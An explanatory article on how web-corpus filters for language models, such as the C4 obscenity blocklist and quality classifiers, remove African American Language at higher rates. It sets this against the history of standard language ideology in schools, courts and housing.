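# How pretraining quality filters encode standard language ideology into model values

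## Pretraining filters and language varieties: the background

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, its pretraining corpus. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard most of what they take from it before any training starts. They do this with automatic filters. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents are good enough to train on, and a toxicity filter is a word list or classifier that removes offensive or harmful text. (A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort text into classes.)

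Audits have found that many of these filters remove African American Language (AAL), and other regional and everyday ways of writing, at higher rates than the standard English of schools and publishers. This finding is relevant to the long-standing study of prestige differences between forms of a language, and to newer research on what trained models infer about the people who write to them. How much the filters contribute to those inferences is far less settled than the removal itself.

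### One web page on its way into a corpus

Some pages on a local message board have people arguing about last night's basketball game, some of them in AAL. The route such a page takes into a corpus varies only slightly by developer. *FLUX* (2026), which introduces its own pipeline, describes the core design of existing ones as largely homogeneous. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts. Its pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents crawled between 2013 and 2024, and a series of rules plus an English detector cut them to 38.7 billion.

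Common Crawl stores the page as code, with menus and adverts around the conversation, so developers first run an extraction program that keeps the readable text. They also check the page's address against lists of adult and spam sites, which takes little compute and removed about 1% of the pool in *Olmo 3*.

A language detector then estimates how likely it is that the text is English. *Olmo 3* keeps pages that score at least 0.65, while *MAP-Neo* (2024), on a bilingual model, requires a score above 0.8. A team building an English model uses this filter to avoid spending its computing budget on other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual corpus, reports that about 40% of web documents meet the 0.65 threshold. Yet the same threshold removed only 2.4% of the pool in *Olmo 3*, where the developers ran this slow step after other rules had removed most of the pages. The share of pages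 a filter removes depends on when it runs, so a small share does not mean that the filter is lenient.

Deliberately crude rules on length, symbols and repetition cut the most, removing roughly 40%, 22% and 13% of the *Olmo 3* pool. *MAP-Neo*, for example, keeps a page only if it has more than 200 characters, an average word length between 3 and 10 letters, at least two very common English words, and repeated phrases below set fractions of the text. Such rules catch empty pages, price lists and spam that repeats a search term hundreds of times. None of them tests for dialect, but they disadvantage short text, so a thread with a handful of one-line replies may fail on length alone, whoever wrote it.

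Some pipelines next apply a word blocklist to keep out pornography and abuse. The simplest version deletes any document that contains a listed word. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German-first model for phones, reports that a profanity step removed 33,421 of the 3,683,040 documents that reached it in one Common Crawl snapshot, just under 1%. Blocklists ignore context, so a strict one would delete an entire basketball thread because of a single curse at the referee.

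Some developers try to improve filtering with toxicity classifiers. People label example comments as offensive or harmless, the classifier learns from the labels, and developers drop new text that scores above a cutoff. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, includes such a filter alongside tests for language, length and personal information. In *Olmo 3*, the steps for processing web text include blocklists of web addresses but no toxicity classifier.

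Developers also train a quality classifier, using two sets of text. One is the reference corpus, which the classifier learns to treat as good. The other is usually a sample of ordinary web pages that nobody has marked as bad. The classifier then scores each new page by how closely it resembles the reference corpus. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, stress how subjective "quality" is and list the reference corpora behind several well-known models. GPT-3's, for example, was a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, while LLaMA's was pages that Wikipedia cites. The good examples in *Olmo 3* are instead mostly answers to questions and conversations with chatbots.

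Quality scores can determine how often text is repeated in training, as well as whether it is excluded. *Olmo 3* sorts pages by topic, divides each topic into 20 quality tiers, and sets a repetition rate for each tier. One illustrative curve drops the bottom 40% of the text and repeats the top 5% seven times. By contrast, *The Common Pile v0.1* sets its threshold so low that the classifier removes only noise.

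Deduplication removes copies, near-copies and passages that recur across pages, because repeated text makes a model worse and more prone to memorizing. In *Olmo 3*, deduplication comes before quality scoring and cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

Some of these steps are meant to remove spam and pornography, but developers choose many of the finer ones using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They train small models on differently filtered text and compare their scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists 16 such trials. A rule that at least 12% of a page's lines must end in punctuation removed a tenth of the text and gave an average accuracy of 42.85%, while a rule against frequent short phrases removed 57% and gave 42.58%. All 16 results lie within one percentage point of each other, which is a weak basis for discarding so much writing. Common benchmarks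 also draw on academic exams and video captions and are unlikely to contain AAL, according to *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AAL in 12 corpora. A filter that deleted every AAL page might therefore not lower a model's scores.

### Varieties, registers and the grammar of a vernacular

Linguists use *variety* for any systematic form of a language that belongs to a region or group. They use *dialect* to mean the same thing, without the negative sense it often has in everyday speech, and everybody speaks at least one. Standard English is the variety that schools and publishers have codified, and a vernacular is everyday speech or writing that they do not treat as standard. Register is how language varies with the occasion, so the same person writes one way in a court filing and another in a group chat. The distinction between variety and register matters for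 filters because vernacular writing appears mostly in casual registers. A classifier that has learned to score encyclopedia articles highly may give the basketball thread a lower score because it is chatty, because it is in AAL, or both, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

AAL is the rule-governed variety that many but not all African Americans use. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum complains in his essay *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* that most English speakers think it is ordinary English with some slang and many errors. Three of its features show why linguists disagree.

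One is habitual *be*, which marks something that recurs. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, as Lisa Green, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, explains in APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety. Speakers restrict *be* to certain contexts, which they would not do if it were a careless mistake. AAL speakers can say that baptismal pools "be behind the choir stands", because the arrangement recurs from church to church, but they would not say this of one particular pool, whose location is fixed. Children learn the rule early. Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student at the same university, showed children a picture of Cookie Monster sick in bed with no cookies while Elmo stood nearby eating some. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", white children tended to point to Elmo and Black children to Cookie Monster. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, the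 Black children understood that it was Elmo. UMass's account gives no counts; Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* dates the experiment to 1998 and puts the children's ages at around five and six.

AAL speakers may also leave out the copula, the linking verb in "She is a teacher". Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, gives both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as grammatical AAL, but the verb stays in "I'm happy" and "It's a dog". These omissions are too regular to be random errors. In Toya Wyatt's research, quoted on the reference page *Zero Copula*, young children left the verb out 35% of the time before a location, 27% before an adjective and 18% before a noun, but less than 1% of the time in the past tense, after *I* or at the end of a clause.

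AAL also has negative concord, which means that a single negation can be marked more than once in a clause. "Dog ain't got no sense", another of Green's examples, means that dogs have no sense. Russian, Polish and Portuguese also have negative concord, and nobody thinks their speakers are confused about logic, so the schoolroom objection that two negatives make a positive is no reason to think AAL speakers are.

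Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently correct and that the others are errors or departures from it. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, quote a well-known description of it as a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language". A person can reject this belief and still find a shared standard useful for contracts or road signs. Linguists reject it, holding that all varieties are equally capable of expression, but schools, courts and landlords have acted on it. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, follows the sociolinguists James and Lesley Milroy in tracing standards to politics and economics rather than to the natural development of the language. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on generative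 AI and dialect, argues that mass schooling in standard languages produced the large stock of uniform text that makes statistical language modeling possible. A pretraining filter encodes the ideology if its scores equate closeness to the standard with quality, whatever its designers think about dialects.

### Finding a dialect in billions of documents

Web corpora are too large to check for dialect by hand. Searching for a single feature of African American Language (AAL) wouldn't work either, because AAL shares many features with other American varieties, according to ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource. Researchers have mostly relied on a dialect-alignment classifier built from tweets and census tables by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016).

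Blodgett and colleagues started with tweets from 2013 that carried US coordinates. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded the proportions of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged each proportion over a user's tweets to get four values for that user, written $\pi_u$. To focus on casual conversation, they removed retweets, messages with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. Because the demographic data describe neighborhoods rather than individuals, they call them a rough proxy for who the author is.

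From these the model learns four lists of word probabilities, one per group. It rests on the assumption that every message mixes the four lists, in proportions $\theta_m$ that tend to resemble the author's neighborhood but can depart from it:

$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\,\pi_u)$$

Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw proportions that sum to one, and $\alpha$ (here 10) controls how closely messages follow the neighborhood. The fitting procedure alternates between guessing which list each word came from and updating the lists. Someone in a mostly Black neighborhood who writes standard English therefore adds few standard words to the African American list.

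New text comes without a location. The classifier divides each word $w_t$ among the lists $k$ according to how common the word is in each list, $\phi_{k,w_t}$, and how much of the remaining text already belongs there, $N_{-t,k}$:

$$q_t(k) \propto (N_{-t,k}+\alpha_k)\,\phi_{k,w_t}$$

The constant $\alpha_k$ is small, 1/16. After a few rounds the values settle, and averaging them over all the words gives four outputs that sum to one. An African American output of 0.8 means, roughly, that four fifths of the words seem to come from that list. Studies commonly use 0.8 as the cutoff for calling a text AAL, though Deas and colleagues also used 0.3 to catch AAL features in documents that are mostly standard English.

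The method holds up well on tweets. Of 31 spellings that earlier work had tied to AAL pronunciation, 30 were more likely under the African American list, and "sholl" for "sure" was about 1,800 times as likely under it as under the others. Habitual *be* was about 12 times as frequent in the tweets of users aligned with that list as in those of white-aligned users. This is good evidence for the method because the model ignores word order and so cannot have learned the construction directly. The method works less well for the "Asian" output, which became a catch-all for foreign languages, including Spanish. Its correlation with the actual neighborhoods was 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three.

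The classifier was developed on tweets, and it makes errors on web pages. Many of the pages that Deas and colleagues extracted with it were lists of search terms and artist names, such as Lil Wayne, with no AAL grammar. AAL-speaking annotators rejected a large share of the text they read, and some of the extracted text was Hawaiian Creole. The classifier can also miss real AAL. Every word in "She a teacher" is ordinary standard English, so a method that only counts words has little evidence that the sentence is AAL.

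False alarms are a bigger problem when AAL is rare. The classifier labeled fewer than 0.2% of documents as AAL in every corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. Suppose one page in 1,000 really is AAL, and the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. About half the pages it flagged would not be AAL, even though it classified 99.9% of all pages correctly. A quality filter could then appear to discriminate against AAL when the flagged pages it removes are mostly lists of rappers' names, which it probably should remove.

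### Model values and the four claims

For the study of filters, a model's values can be defined as measurable dispositions: which texts it prefers, what it attributes to their writers and which variety it treats as the default. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models for such dispositions using perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to the model. All six gave lower perplexity to a standard English continuation than to one in African American Language (AAL), even after an AAL opening. Perplexity reflects difficulty as well as preference, since informal spelling is harder to predict. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the models differed. After an AAL opening, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose the AAL one 63.4% of the time.

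*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces such dispositions to a chain of causes in which filters remove AAL from the pretraining corpora, models therefore see little of it, and reward models, which developers train to score replies as people would, then penalize it again. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) looks for bias at each stage, from the splitting of text into tokens to post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The chain is plausible, but it consists of four claims that each need their own evidence.

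1. Filters remove vernacular text at higher rates than standard text. A fair test has to compare writing of similar topic and register, or it may only show that filters dislike chat and song lyrics.

2. The removal changes the model. This does not follow automatically, because a filter can only take out what the crawl brought in. Deas and colleagues suspect that sources matter more than filters, given how little natural AAL conversation is on the web to begin with. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ in nothing but the filter.

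3. The change favors standard speakers and their norms. It could in principle go the other way, since some of the AAL-like text on the web is caricature or corporate imitation, and a model might be better off without it.

4. Post-training corrects, hides or strengthens the effect. An assistant may have learned to say nothing rude about dialect speakers while the base model's associations survive underneath, and a reward model that marks AAL down would add a preference that no pretraining filter put there.

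## How schools, courts and landlords have judged vernacular English

On December 18, 1996, the school board of Oakland, California, declared that the everyday speech of its African American pupils was a language in its own right. The board called it Ebonics, from "ebony" and "phonics". African American pupils made up 53% of the district's 52,300 students. Their average grade was 1.8 on a four-point scale, and they filled 71% of the places in special education, as Schnaiberg reported in *'Ebonics' Vote Puts Oakland In Maelstrom* (1997). Linguists had been describing the grammar of African American Language (AAL) for about thirty years, but the quarrel that followed the board's declaration suggests that few people outside the field knew of their work.

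### The Oakland resolution

The board's wording did not help its case. In its resolution, which Education Week printed as *Full Text of 'Ebonics' Resolution Adopted by Oakland Board* (1997), the board asserted that "African Language Systems" are "genetically based and not a dialect of English". It ordered a program to teach pupils in this "primary language", both to preserve it and to help them master English. In an attached policy statement, the board also claimed for these pupils the bilingual-education money that supported pupils from homes where a language other than English dominates.

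Historical linguists call languages genetically related when they descend from a common ancestor, but to newspaper readers the phrase looked like a claim about race. Most linguists also regard AAL as a variety of English. On January 15 the board amended the resolution, and LINGUIST List posted the new version as *Revised Oakland resolution on Ebonics* (1997). The board now described AAL as having "origins in West and Niger-Congo languages" and as "not merely" a dialect of English, and it removed the order to teach pupils in AAL.

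By then the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had called the Oakland school board's decision "an unacceptable surrender borderlining on disgrace", Inter Press Service reported. *The New York Times* dismissed Ebonics as "urban slang" in an editorial quoted by American Heritage. Richard Riley, the US education secretary, refused federal bilingual funds because the government regarded AAL as a nonstandard form of English. The board wanted to expand Standard English Proficiency, a program dating from 1981, though critics thought it was replacing English lessons with slang. Teachers in the program learned how AAL grammar works, then led pupils through contrastive analysis, practice in turning AAL sentences into standard ones. Schnaiberg counted 125 teachers in 26 Oakland schools taking the training. The amendments mollified Jackson, according to The Minnesota Daily's *Ebonics spoken here, despite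 the controversy*.

Linguists had already supported the board. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), which members approved on January 3, described AAL as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "lazy" and "broken English". It gave little weight to whether AAL was called a language or a dialect, since that distinction is usually political. People call Chinese varieties "dialects" even when their speakers cannot understand one another, and call Swedish and Norwegian separate languages although their speakers generally can. The society praised the goal of teaching standard English and judged the decision to build on pupils' own variety "linguistically and pedagogically sound", but it did not endorse the board's claims about African origins.

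### Beliefs that justify a ranking

Many of Oakland's critics were voicing what the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein had called language ideologies in 1979. In a passage that Ugwuanyi quotes, he defined these as beliefs that people put forward to rationalize or justify the way they think a language is built and used. Such beliefs can be sincere. An employer who turns down an AAL speaker on the grounds that double negatives are illogical has voiced one, and probably believes it.

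James and Lesley Milroy, in *Authority in Language*, treat a standard as the result of a long process that suppresses optional variation. Chaucer, for example, freely used multiple negatives, but later writers, grammarians and schoolteachers drove the construction out of educated prose. AAL and many British dialects kept it. Teenagers in a group chat have norms too, but the linguist Ana Deumert, whose work *Versteasch du mi?* draws on, reserves the term "standard language" for norms that institutions enforce, as schools do through exams.

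Rosina Lippi-Green calls the standard language a myth because it is an idealized, uniform language that nobody quite speaks. She blames schools, courts, employers and the media for sustaining belief in it, and her examples include Disney cartoons. Rickford and King's *Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016) cites the mocking crows in *Dumbo* and the mean hyenas in *The Lion King*, which teach children to associate "dialect" with unsavory characters.

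People whose speech is ranked low often accept the ranking. To explain this, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu compared speech to goods on a market, where schools and employers help decide what each way of speaking is worth and the standard is worth the most. He argued that schools teach almost everyone to recognize the standard as better but teach far fewer people to master it. As a result, many people are ashamed of how they talk.

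Linguists call this openly acknowledged status overt prestige. A vernacular can also have covert prestige, meaning its speakers value it among themselves as a mark of loyalty or toughness. When Peter Trudgill surveyed the English city of Norwich in the 1960s, many men claimed to use local pronunciations more often than his recordings showed. Covert prestige helps explain why AAL survives the penalties against it. Very little covert prestige is reflected in Wikipedia, however, so a quality classifier that uses Wikipedia as its reference corpus learns only from overt prestige.

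### One speaker, two voices

People rarely admit to judging someone by dialect, and they may not know they do it. Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, found a way to measure it in 1960. In his matched-guise method, judges hear the same passage in two languages or varieties and rate the speakers, unaware that one person recorded both. Because the voice and content stay the same, a difference in ratings suggests that the judges are reacting to the language or variety. Lambert and his colleagues asked Montreal students to rate English and French guises on 14 traits, including intelligence, kindness and height. English-speaking students favored the English guises on about half of the traits, and French-speaking students favored them on more.

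Later studies, including some with a design that researchers have since adapted to language models, found that listeners do not always defer so completely. Rickford and King summarize a 1969 study by Tucker and Lambert in which Black and white college students in the American South all ranked the speech of network broadcasters first among six varieties. The Black students ranked educated Black southern speech second and educated white southern speech last. The white students ranked educated white southern speech second, and their last choice was a variety that listeners identified as Black 89% of the time. But Tucker and Lambert used different speakers for the different varieties, as Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh note in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (1999), so individual voices may explain some of the differences in ranking.

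Low ratings of AAL are unjust partly because its speakers can reason well in it. In the 1960s, some educators wrongly believed that poor Black children came to school with hardly any usable language, and cited tests in which the children barely spoke.

William Labov attacked this view in "The Logic of Nonstandard English" (1969), drawing on research in South Harlem. The US Office of Education had funded the research to find out whether language differences explained reading failure in inner-city schools, according to Penn Today's *EBONICS* (1997). Labov argued that the test itself made children go quiet. An eight-year-old called Leon said almost nothing to an adult interviewer. When the same interviewer came back with potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and brought up taboo words, the two boys competed to talk.

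Labov also analyzed an argument about heaven by Larry, a 15-year-old who spoke strongly vernacular AAL. Larry reasoned that people picture God in every color, that nobody really knows there is a God, and that therefore nobody can promise a good person a place in heaven. Labov set this out as a chain of propositions and found it more tightly argued than the answer of a college-educated speaker of standard English, who hedged and repeated himself. Labov picked both speakers, so the comparison doesn't show how speakers of either variety reason on average. But one sound argument in AAL is enough to refute the claim that its grammar cannot express logic. *Ebonics debate brings fame to linguistics prof* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1997) reports that Labov made the same point to a Senate hearing on Ebonics that year, calling AAL "capable of conveying complex logic and reasoning".

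### Landlords on the telephone

Questionnaire ratings have no direct consequences for the speaker, so Purnell and colleagues ran a matched-guise test on landlords in the San Francisco Bay Area, where access to housing was at stake. One of the three researchers, the linguist John Baugh, is African American and speaks AAL, Chicano English and standard English. He had run into trouble when looking for an apartment there himself. He phoned landlords who had advertised in newspapers, calling each one once in each dialect, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart. He gave a different name and return number for each guise but always opened with the same sentence about the advertised apartment.

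The table gives the percentage of calls that won him an appointment, beside the white share of the population in the 1990 census.

| Locality | White residents | AAL guise | Chicano English guise | Standard guise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
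| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

In Woodside, Baugh lost more than 40 percentage points by switching from standard English to AAL, but in East Palo Alto he did worst with standard English. Landlords probably guessed the caller's race and favored people they thought would fit the neighborhood, since a simple preference for prestigious speech should have favored standard English everywhere.

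Baugh knew what the study was testing and could have exaggerated the accents, so the researchers played his recordings and those of 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students. The students correctly identified his AAL guise as a Black man's voice 84% of the time, which is within the range for the other African American speakers. This shows that his AAL guise was recognizable, but it doesn't rule out that he spoke slightly more coldly on some calls.

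In a further test, 50 white students in Delaware heard only the word "hello", which lasted less than half a second, and chose the right variety 72% of the time. Guessing would have given 33%. The students did worse on AAL than that much-quoted average, recognizing it in 923 of 2,000 trials and mistaking it for standard English in 842.

A landlord on the phone hears both accent and grammar, whereas a text filter has only the written words. In *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, Massey and Lundy tried to separate the effects of accent and grammar. In the spring of 1999, Massey's students at the University of Pennsylvania made 474 calls about 79 rental units in and around Philadelphia. White students read a script in middle-class white English. Black students read it either in standard grammar with a Black accent or in AAL with its own grammar. The Black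 callers who used standard grammar had less access to housing than the white callers, and those who used AAL grammar had less still. Agents with answering machines could screen out callers without speaking to them, by choosing which calls to return.

The figures in Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals* suggest that grammar sometimes added little to the effect of race. Agents raised credit as a possible problem with 3% of white men and 10% of Black men, whichever style the Black men used. They did so with 21% of Black women who used standard grammar and 23% of those who used AAL grammar. But women who used AAL grammar had to make about two calls for every one a white man made, and their application fees averaged $32 more.

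Both studies date from the 1990s and cover one metropolitan area each, so they are weak evidence about how landlords elsewhere treat AAL speakers today.

### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

In 2012 George Zimmerman, a neighborhood watch volunteer in Sanford, Florida, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black 17-year-old. Martin had been on the phone with his friend Rachel Jeantel until moments earlier. At Zimmerman's trial in 2013 Jeantel, then 19, testified for nearly six hours, longer than any other witness. She said Martin had been trying to get away, which contradicted Zimmerman's account. The jury acquitted Zimmerman, and one juror later said nobody had mentioned Jeantel in more than 16 hours of deliberation. Another juror, known as B37, told CNN that Jeantel was hard to understand and not credible. Strangers online called her an idiot who could not speak English.

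Rickford and King checked that last charge against almost 15 hours of recordings. Jeantel left the -s off third-person verbs ("it make him hungry") in 119 of 120 cases and off possessives ("his daddy fiancée house") in 107 of 113, but off plurals in only 42 of 157. A careless speaker would have no reason to treat the three so differently. Earlier studies of AAL-speaking teenagers in Harlem, Detroit and California had also found the -s missing far less often from plurals than from verbs and possessives. Jeantel omitted the plural -s more often than those teenagers did, perhaps because of the Caribbean varieties common in her Miami neighborhood. She also adjusted to her audience, omitting it just 11% of the time in a CNN interview after the trial.

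It is hard to say whether Rachel Jeantel's dialect contributed to George Zimmerman's acquittal. Her voice was low and breathy and the courtroom had poor acoustics, although she measured about as loud as the prosecutor. The jurors had no transcript and did not ask to hear her testimony again. In *Language on Trial* (2023), King and Rickford acknowledge other possible reasons for the acquittal, such as the decision to charge Zimmerman with murder rather than manslaughter.

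Experiments make it plausible that jurors misunderstood her. In AAL, stressed *BIN* places a state in the distant past, so "She BIN married" means that she has been married for a long time and still is. In a 1975 study by Rickford, 23 of 25 Black respondents understood this sentence, compared with 8 of 25 white respondents. Court reporters also misunderstand AAL. Taylor Jones and colleagues played recordings of it to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, who must score 95% on a transcription test to be certified. King and Rickford report that their accuracy was 59.5% in transcribing whole utterances and 33% in paraphrasing them.

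Such errors can change the meaning of evidence. In one California jail call, a suspect complained that another man "come tell me bout I'm gonna take the TV". The police transcriber could not make out the beginning and wrote only "I'm gonna take the TV", which makes the other man's words look like the suspect's own plan.

Jurors may also distrust a dialect they understand. In a matched-guise experiment with 119 people, Dixon, Mahoney and Cocks (2002) found that listeners thought a suspect was more likely to be guilty when he spoke with a Birmingham accent than with a standard British one. Kurinec and Weaver (2019) found that jurors judged AAL-speaking defendants and defense witnesses less credible and less educated, and returned more guilty verdicts. It may not be possible to separate comprehension from attitude. In Nigeria in the 1950s, the low-status Nembe told the linguist Hans Wolff that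 they could understand the high-status Kalabari, but the Kalabari said they could not understand the Nembe.

### Should schools teach the standard?

An obvious remedy for these penalties is to teach every child standard English. Lisa Delpit, a Black American educator, argued for this in "The Silenced Dialogue" (1988). Middle-class children learn the language of power at home, she wrote, so teachers who don't teach it explicitly, out of respect for other children's speech, shut those other children out. Delpit also wanted pupils to learn that the standard is arbitrary and to learn whose interests it serves. Rickford and King largely agree, and say that linguists can be "idealistic and patronizing" on this point. They cite a 1978 study in East Palo Alto, where Black parents valued both the vernacular and standard English, and the poorer parents relied on schools to teach the standard.

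In *Language Is Power* (1997), the British writer John Honey accused linguists of trapping poor children by telling them that all varieties are equal, and maintained that standard English has greater expressive resources. It does have a larger technical vocabulary, because scientists and lawyers built one by writing in it for centuries, but they could have done the same in another variety. Honey could have argued for teaching standard English without claiming that it is more expressive, because children need it for exams and jobs either way.

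Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa, in "Undoing Appropriateness" (2015), object to a compromise many schools have adopted, which treats AAL as fine at home and standard English as "appropriate" for class. Teachers no longer call AAL wrong, but its speakers still have to give it up in class. Flores and Rosa add that listeners judge Black and Latino speakers' language as deficient even when they use standard English. April Baker-Bell, in *Linguistic Justice* (2020), argues that code-switching lessons ask Black pupils to accommodate racism, and that teachers should help them examine that racism instead.

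There is good evidence that listeners' expectations affect what they hear. Rickford and King describe a 1973 study by Williams in which teachers heard the same recording of standard English with different videos. They thought the speech was more standard when the video showed a white child than when it showed a Black or Mexican American child. In Rubin's 1992 study, American undergraduates listened to a lecture by a native English speaker from Ohio while looking at a picture, and they found the lecture more accented and harder to follow if the picture showed an Asian face.

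The telephone studies partly support each side. They show that standard English is worth having but does not end racial discrimination. Baugh got far more appointments in Woodside when he used standard English, as Delpit would expect. But he did so by sounding white to landlords who could not see him, and in Philadelphia, Black-accented callers who used standard grammar still fared worse than white callers.

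Schools can teach standard English without suppressing the vernacular. In the late 1970s, researchers followed more than 500 pupils for four months. Some of them began with reading materials in AAL, moved to a transitional form and finished in standard English. Schnaiberg reports that this group made much greater progress than pupils in ordinary remedial classes. Rickford and King describe similar gains from the *Bridge* readers, but the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, declined to extend them beyond the experimental phase after critics objected to dialect in schoolbooks. Oakland's results were encouraging but covered too few pupils for the district to advertise them.

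The distinction between usefulness and superiority also applies to pretraining filters. A developer who wants a model to write good standard English has a reason to include plenty of it in the training data, but not to score African American Language (AAL) as low-quality text.

### Why there is so much uniform text

Schools and publishers influenced what people wrote down long before anyone filtered a web crawl. *Versteasch du mi?* takes up the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that phonetic spelling, standardized print literacy and linguistic nationalism were among the conditions that made language models possible. A model that predicts the next word learns from regularities. When millions of people who pronounce a word differently have learned to spell it the same way, their writing gives the model many examples of one spelling instead of a few examples each of several. Governments promoted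 a common language largely to build nations, and today's developers, whose motives are mostly commercial, train models on the resulting text.

This history helps explain why so little AAL reaches the web even before filtering, since its speakers learned to read and write in schools that taught standard English. The standard's advantage may not last, however. *Versteasch du mi?* points out that more people accept standard languages as "best" than use them, so a growing supply of informal writing could reduce that advantage if it gets past the filters.

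## The word blocklist of the C4 corpus

In 2019, researchers at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from English web pages, deleting every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. An audit two years later found that this rule removed pages in African American Language (AAL) at nearly seven times the rate of pages in white-aligned English. Later teams borrowed many of C4's rules, so the audit is also relevant to models other than those Google trained on the corpus.

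### How Google cleaned the crawl

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues needed clean text to train T5, a model they tested on translation, summarization and question answering in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Common Crawl produced about 20 terabytes of scraped text a month, but most of it was gibberish, menus, error messages or duplicates.

C4's filters kept only lines from the April 2019 crawl that had at least three words and ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They removed pages that had fewer than five sentences, the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose. They also removed lines containing the word "Javascript", since many were warnings to enable it, and kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Each page also had to score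 at least 0.99 for the probability of being English on a language detector, far above the 0.65 that *Olmo 3* used later. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

Some of these rules probably removed a lot of casual writing. People often leave the period off a one-line reply, so the basketball thread might have lost most of its lines before the obscenity check.

The blocklist rule removed any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Raffel and colleagues explain the rule only briefly, saying that offensive language, placeholder text and source code were all unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying.

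### A list made for a search box

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock image company. The accompanying page, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, explains that Shutterstock uses the list to filter its autocomplete and recommendations. The company admits that the choice of words is subjective and says it asks of each one, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The list covers 27 languages, including Klingon. Shutterstock also suggests using it to liven up a game of Scrabble and invites the public to add entries.

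Shutterstock's question is sensible for a search box, where a missing suggestion means the user types a few more letters. C4 removes an entire page if it contains any word on the same list.

The English list had about 400 entries when *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) described it. Nearly all concern sex, and a handful are racial slurs or terms linked to white supremacy, such as "swastika". The entries include "sex" itself and a spelling of the N-word ending in -a, which many Black speakers have reclaimed. Nothing on the list concerns grammar, so a page full of sentences like "She a teacher" would pass if it contained no listed word.

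### C4 with and without the list

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released three versions of the corpus. One contains every page identified as English, with no other cleaning (1.1 billion documents). Another applies every rule except the blocklist (395 million), and the third is C4 itself (365 million). The last two differ only in the blocklist, which therefore removed about 30 million documents.

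That effect was 30 million documents, or 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while those that stayed averaged about 430. This is what one would expect from a rule that needs only one match. If each word on a page has a small chance $p$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words survives with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If listed words occurred independently at a rate of one in 2,000, a 400-word page would pass the blocklist 82% of the time and a 1,400-word page only 50%. In practice, obscenities cluster on certain pages, so length matters less than in this calculation, but a long discussion thread is still more likely to be removed than a short one that uses listed words at the same rate.

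To compare varieties, Dodge and colleagues ran the dialect-alignment classifier on the documents and gave each the label with the highest output, a looser rule than the usual 0.8 cutoff. The table shows each variety's removal rate and its share of the finished corpus. The last column is calculated from those figures by dividing each final share by the variety's survival rate, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%.

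| Label | Removed by the list | Left from every 100 pages | Share of C4 | Share before the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 42% | 58 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 94 | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Other | 7.2% | 93 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The ratio of AAL to white-aligned pages fell by about 38%:

$$\frac{1-0.42}{1-0.062}=\frac{0.58}{0.938}\approx 0.62$$

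There had been roughly one AAL page for every 860 white-aligned pages, and afterwards there was one for every 1,400. (The removal rates imply that the list cut 6.3% of all pages, a little less than the 7.6% implied by the document counts, so the calculated shares are approximate.)

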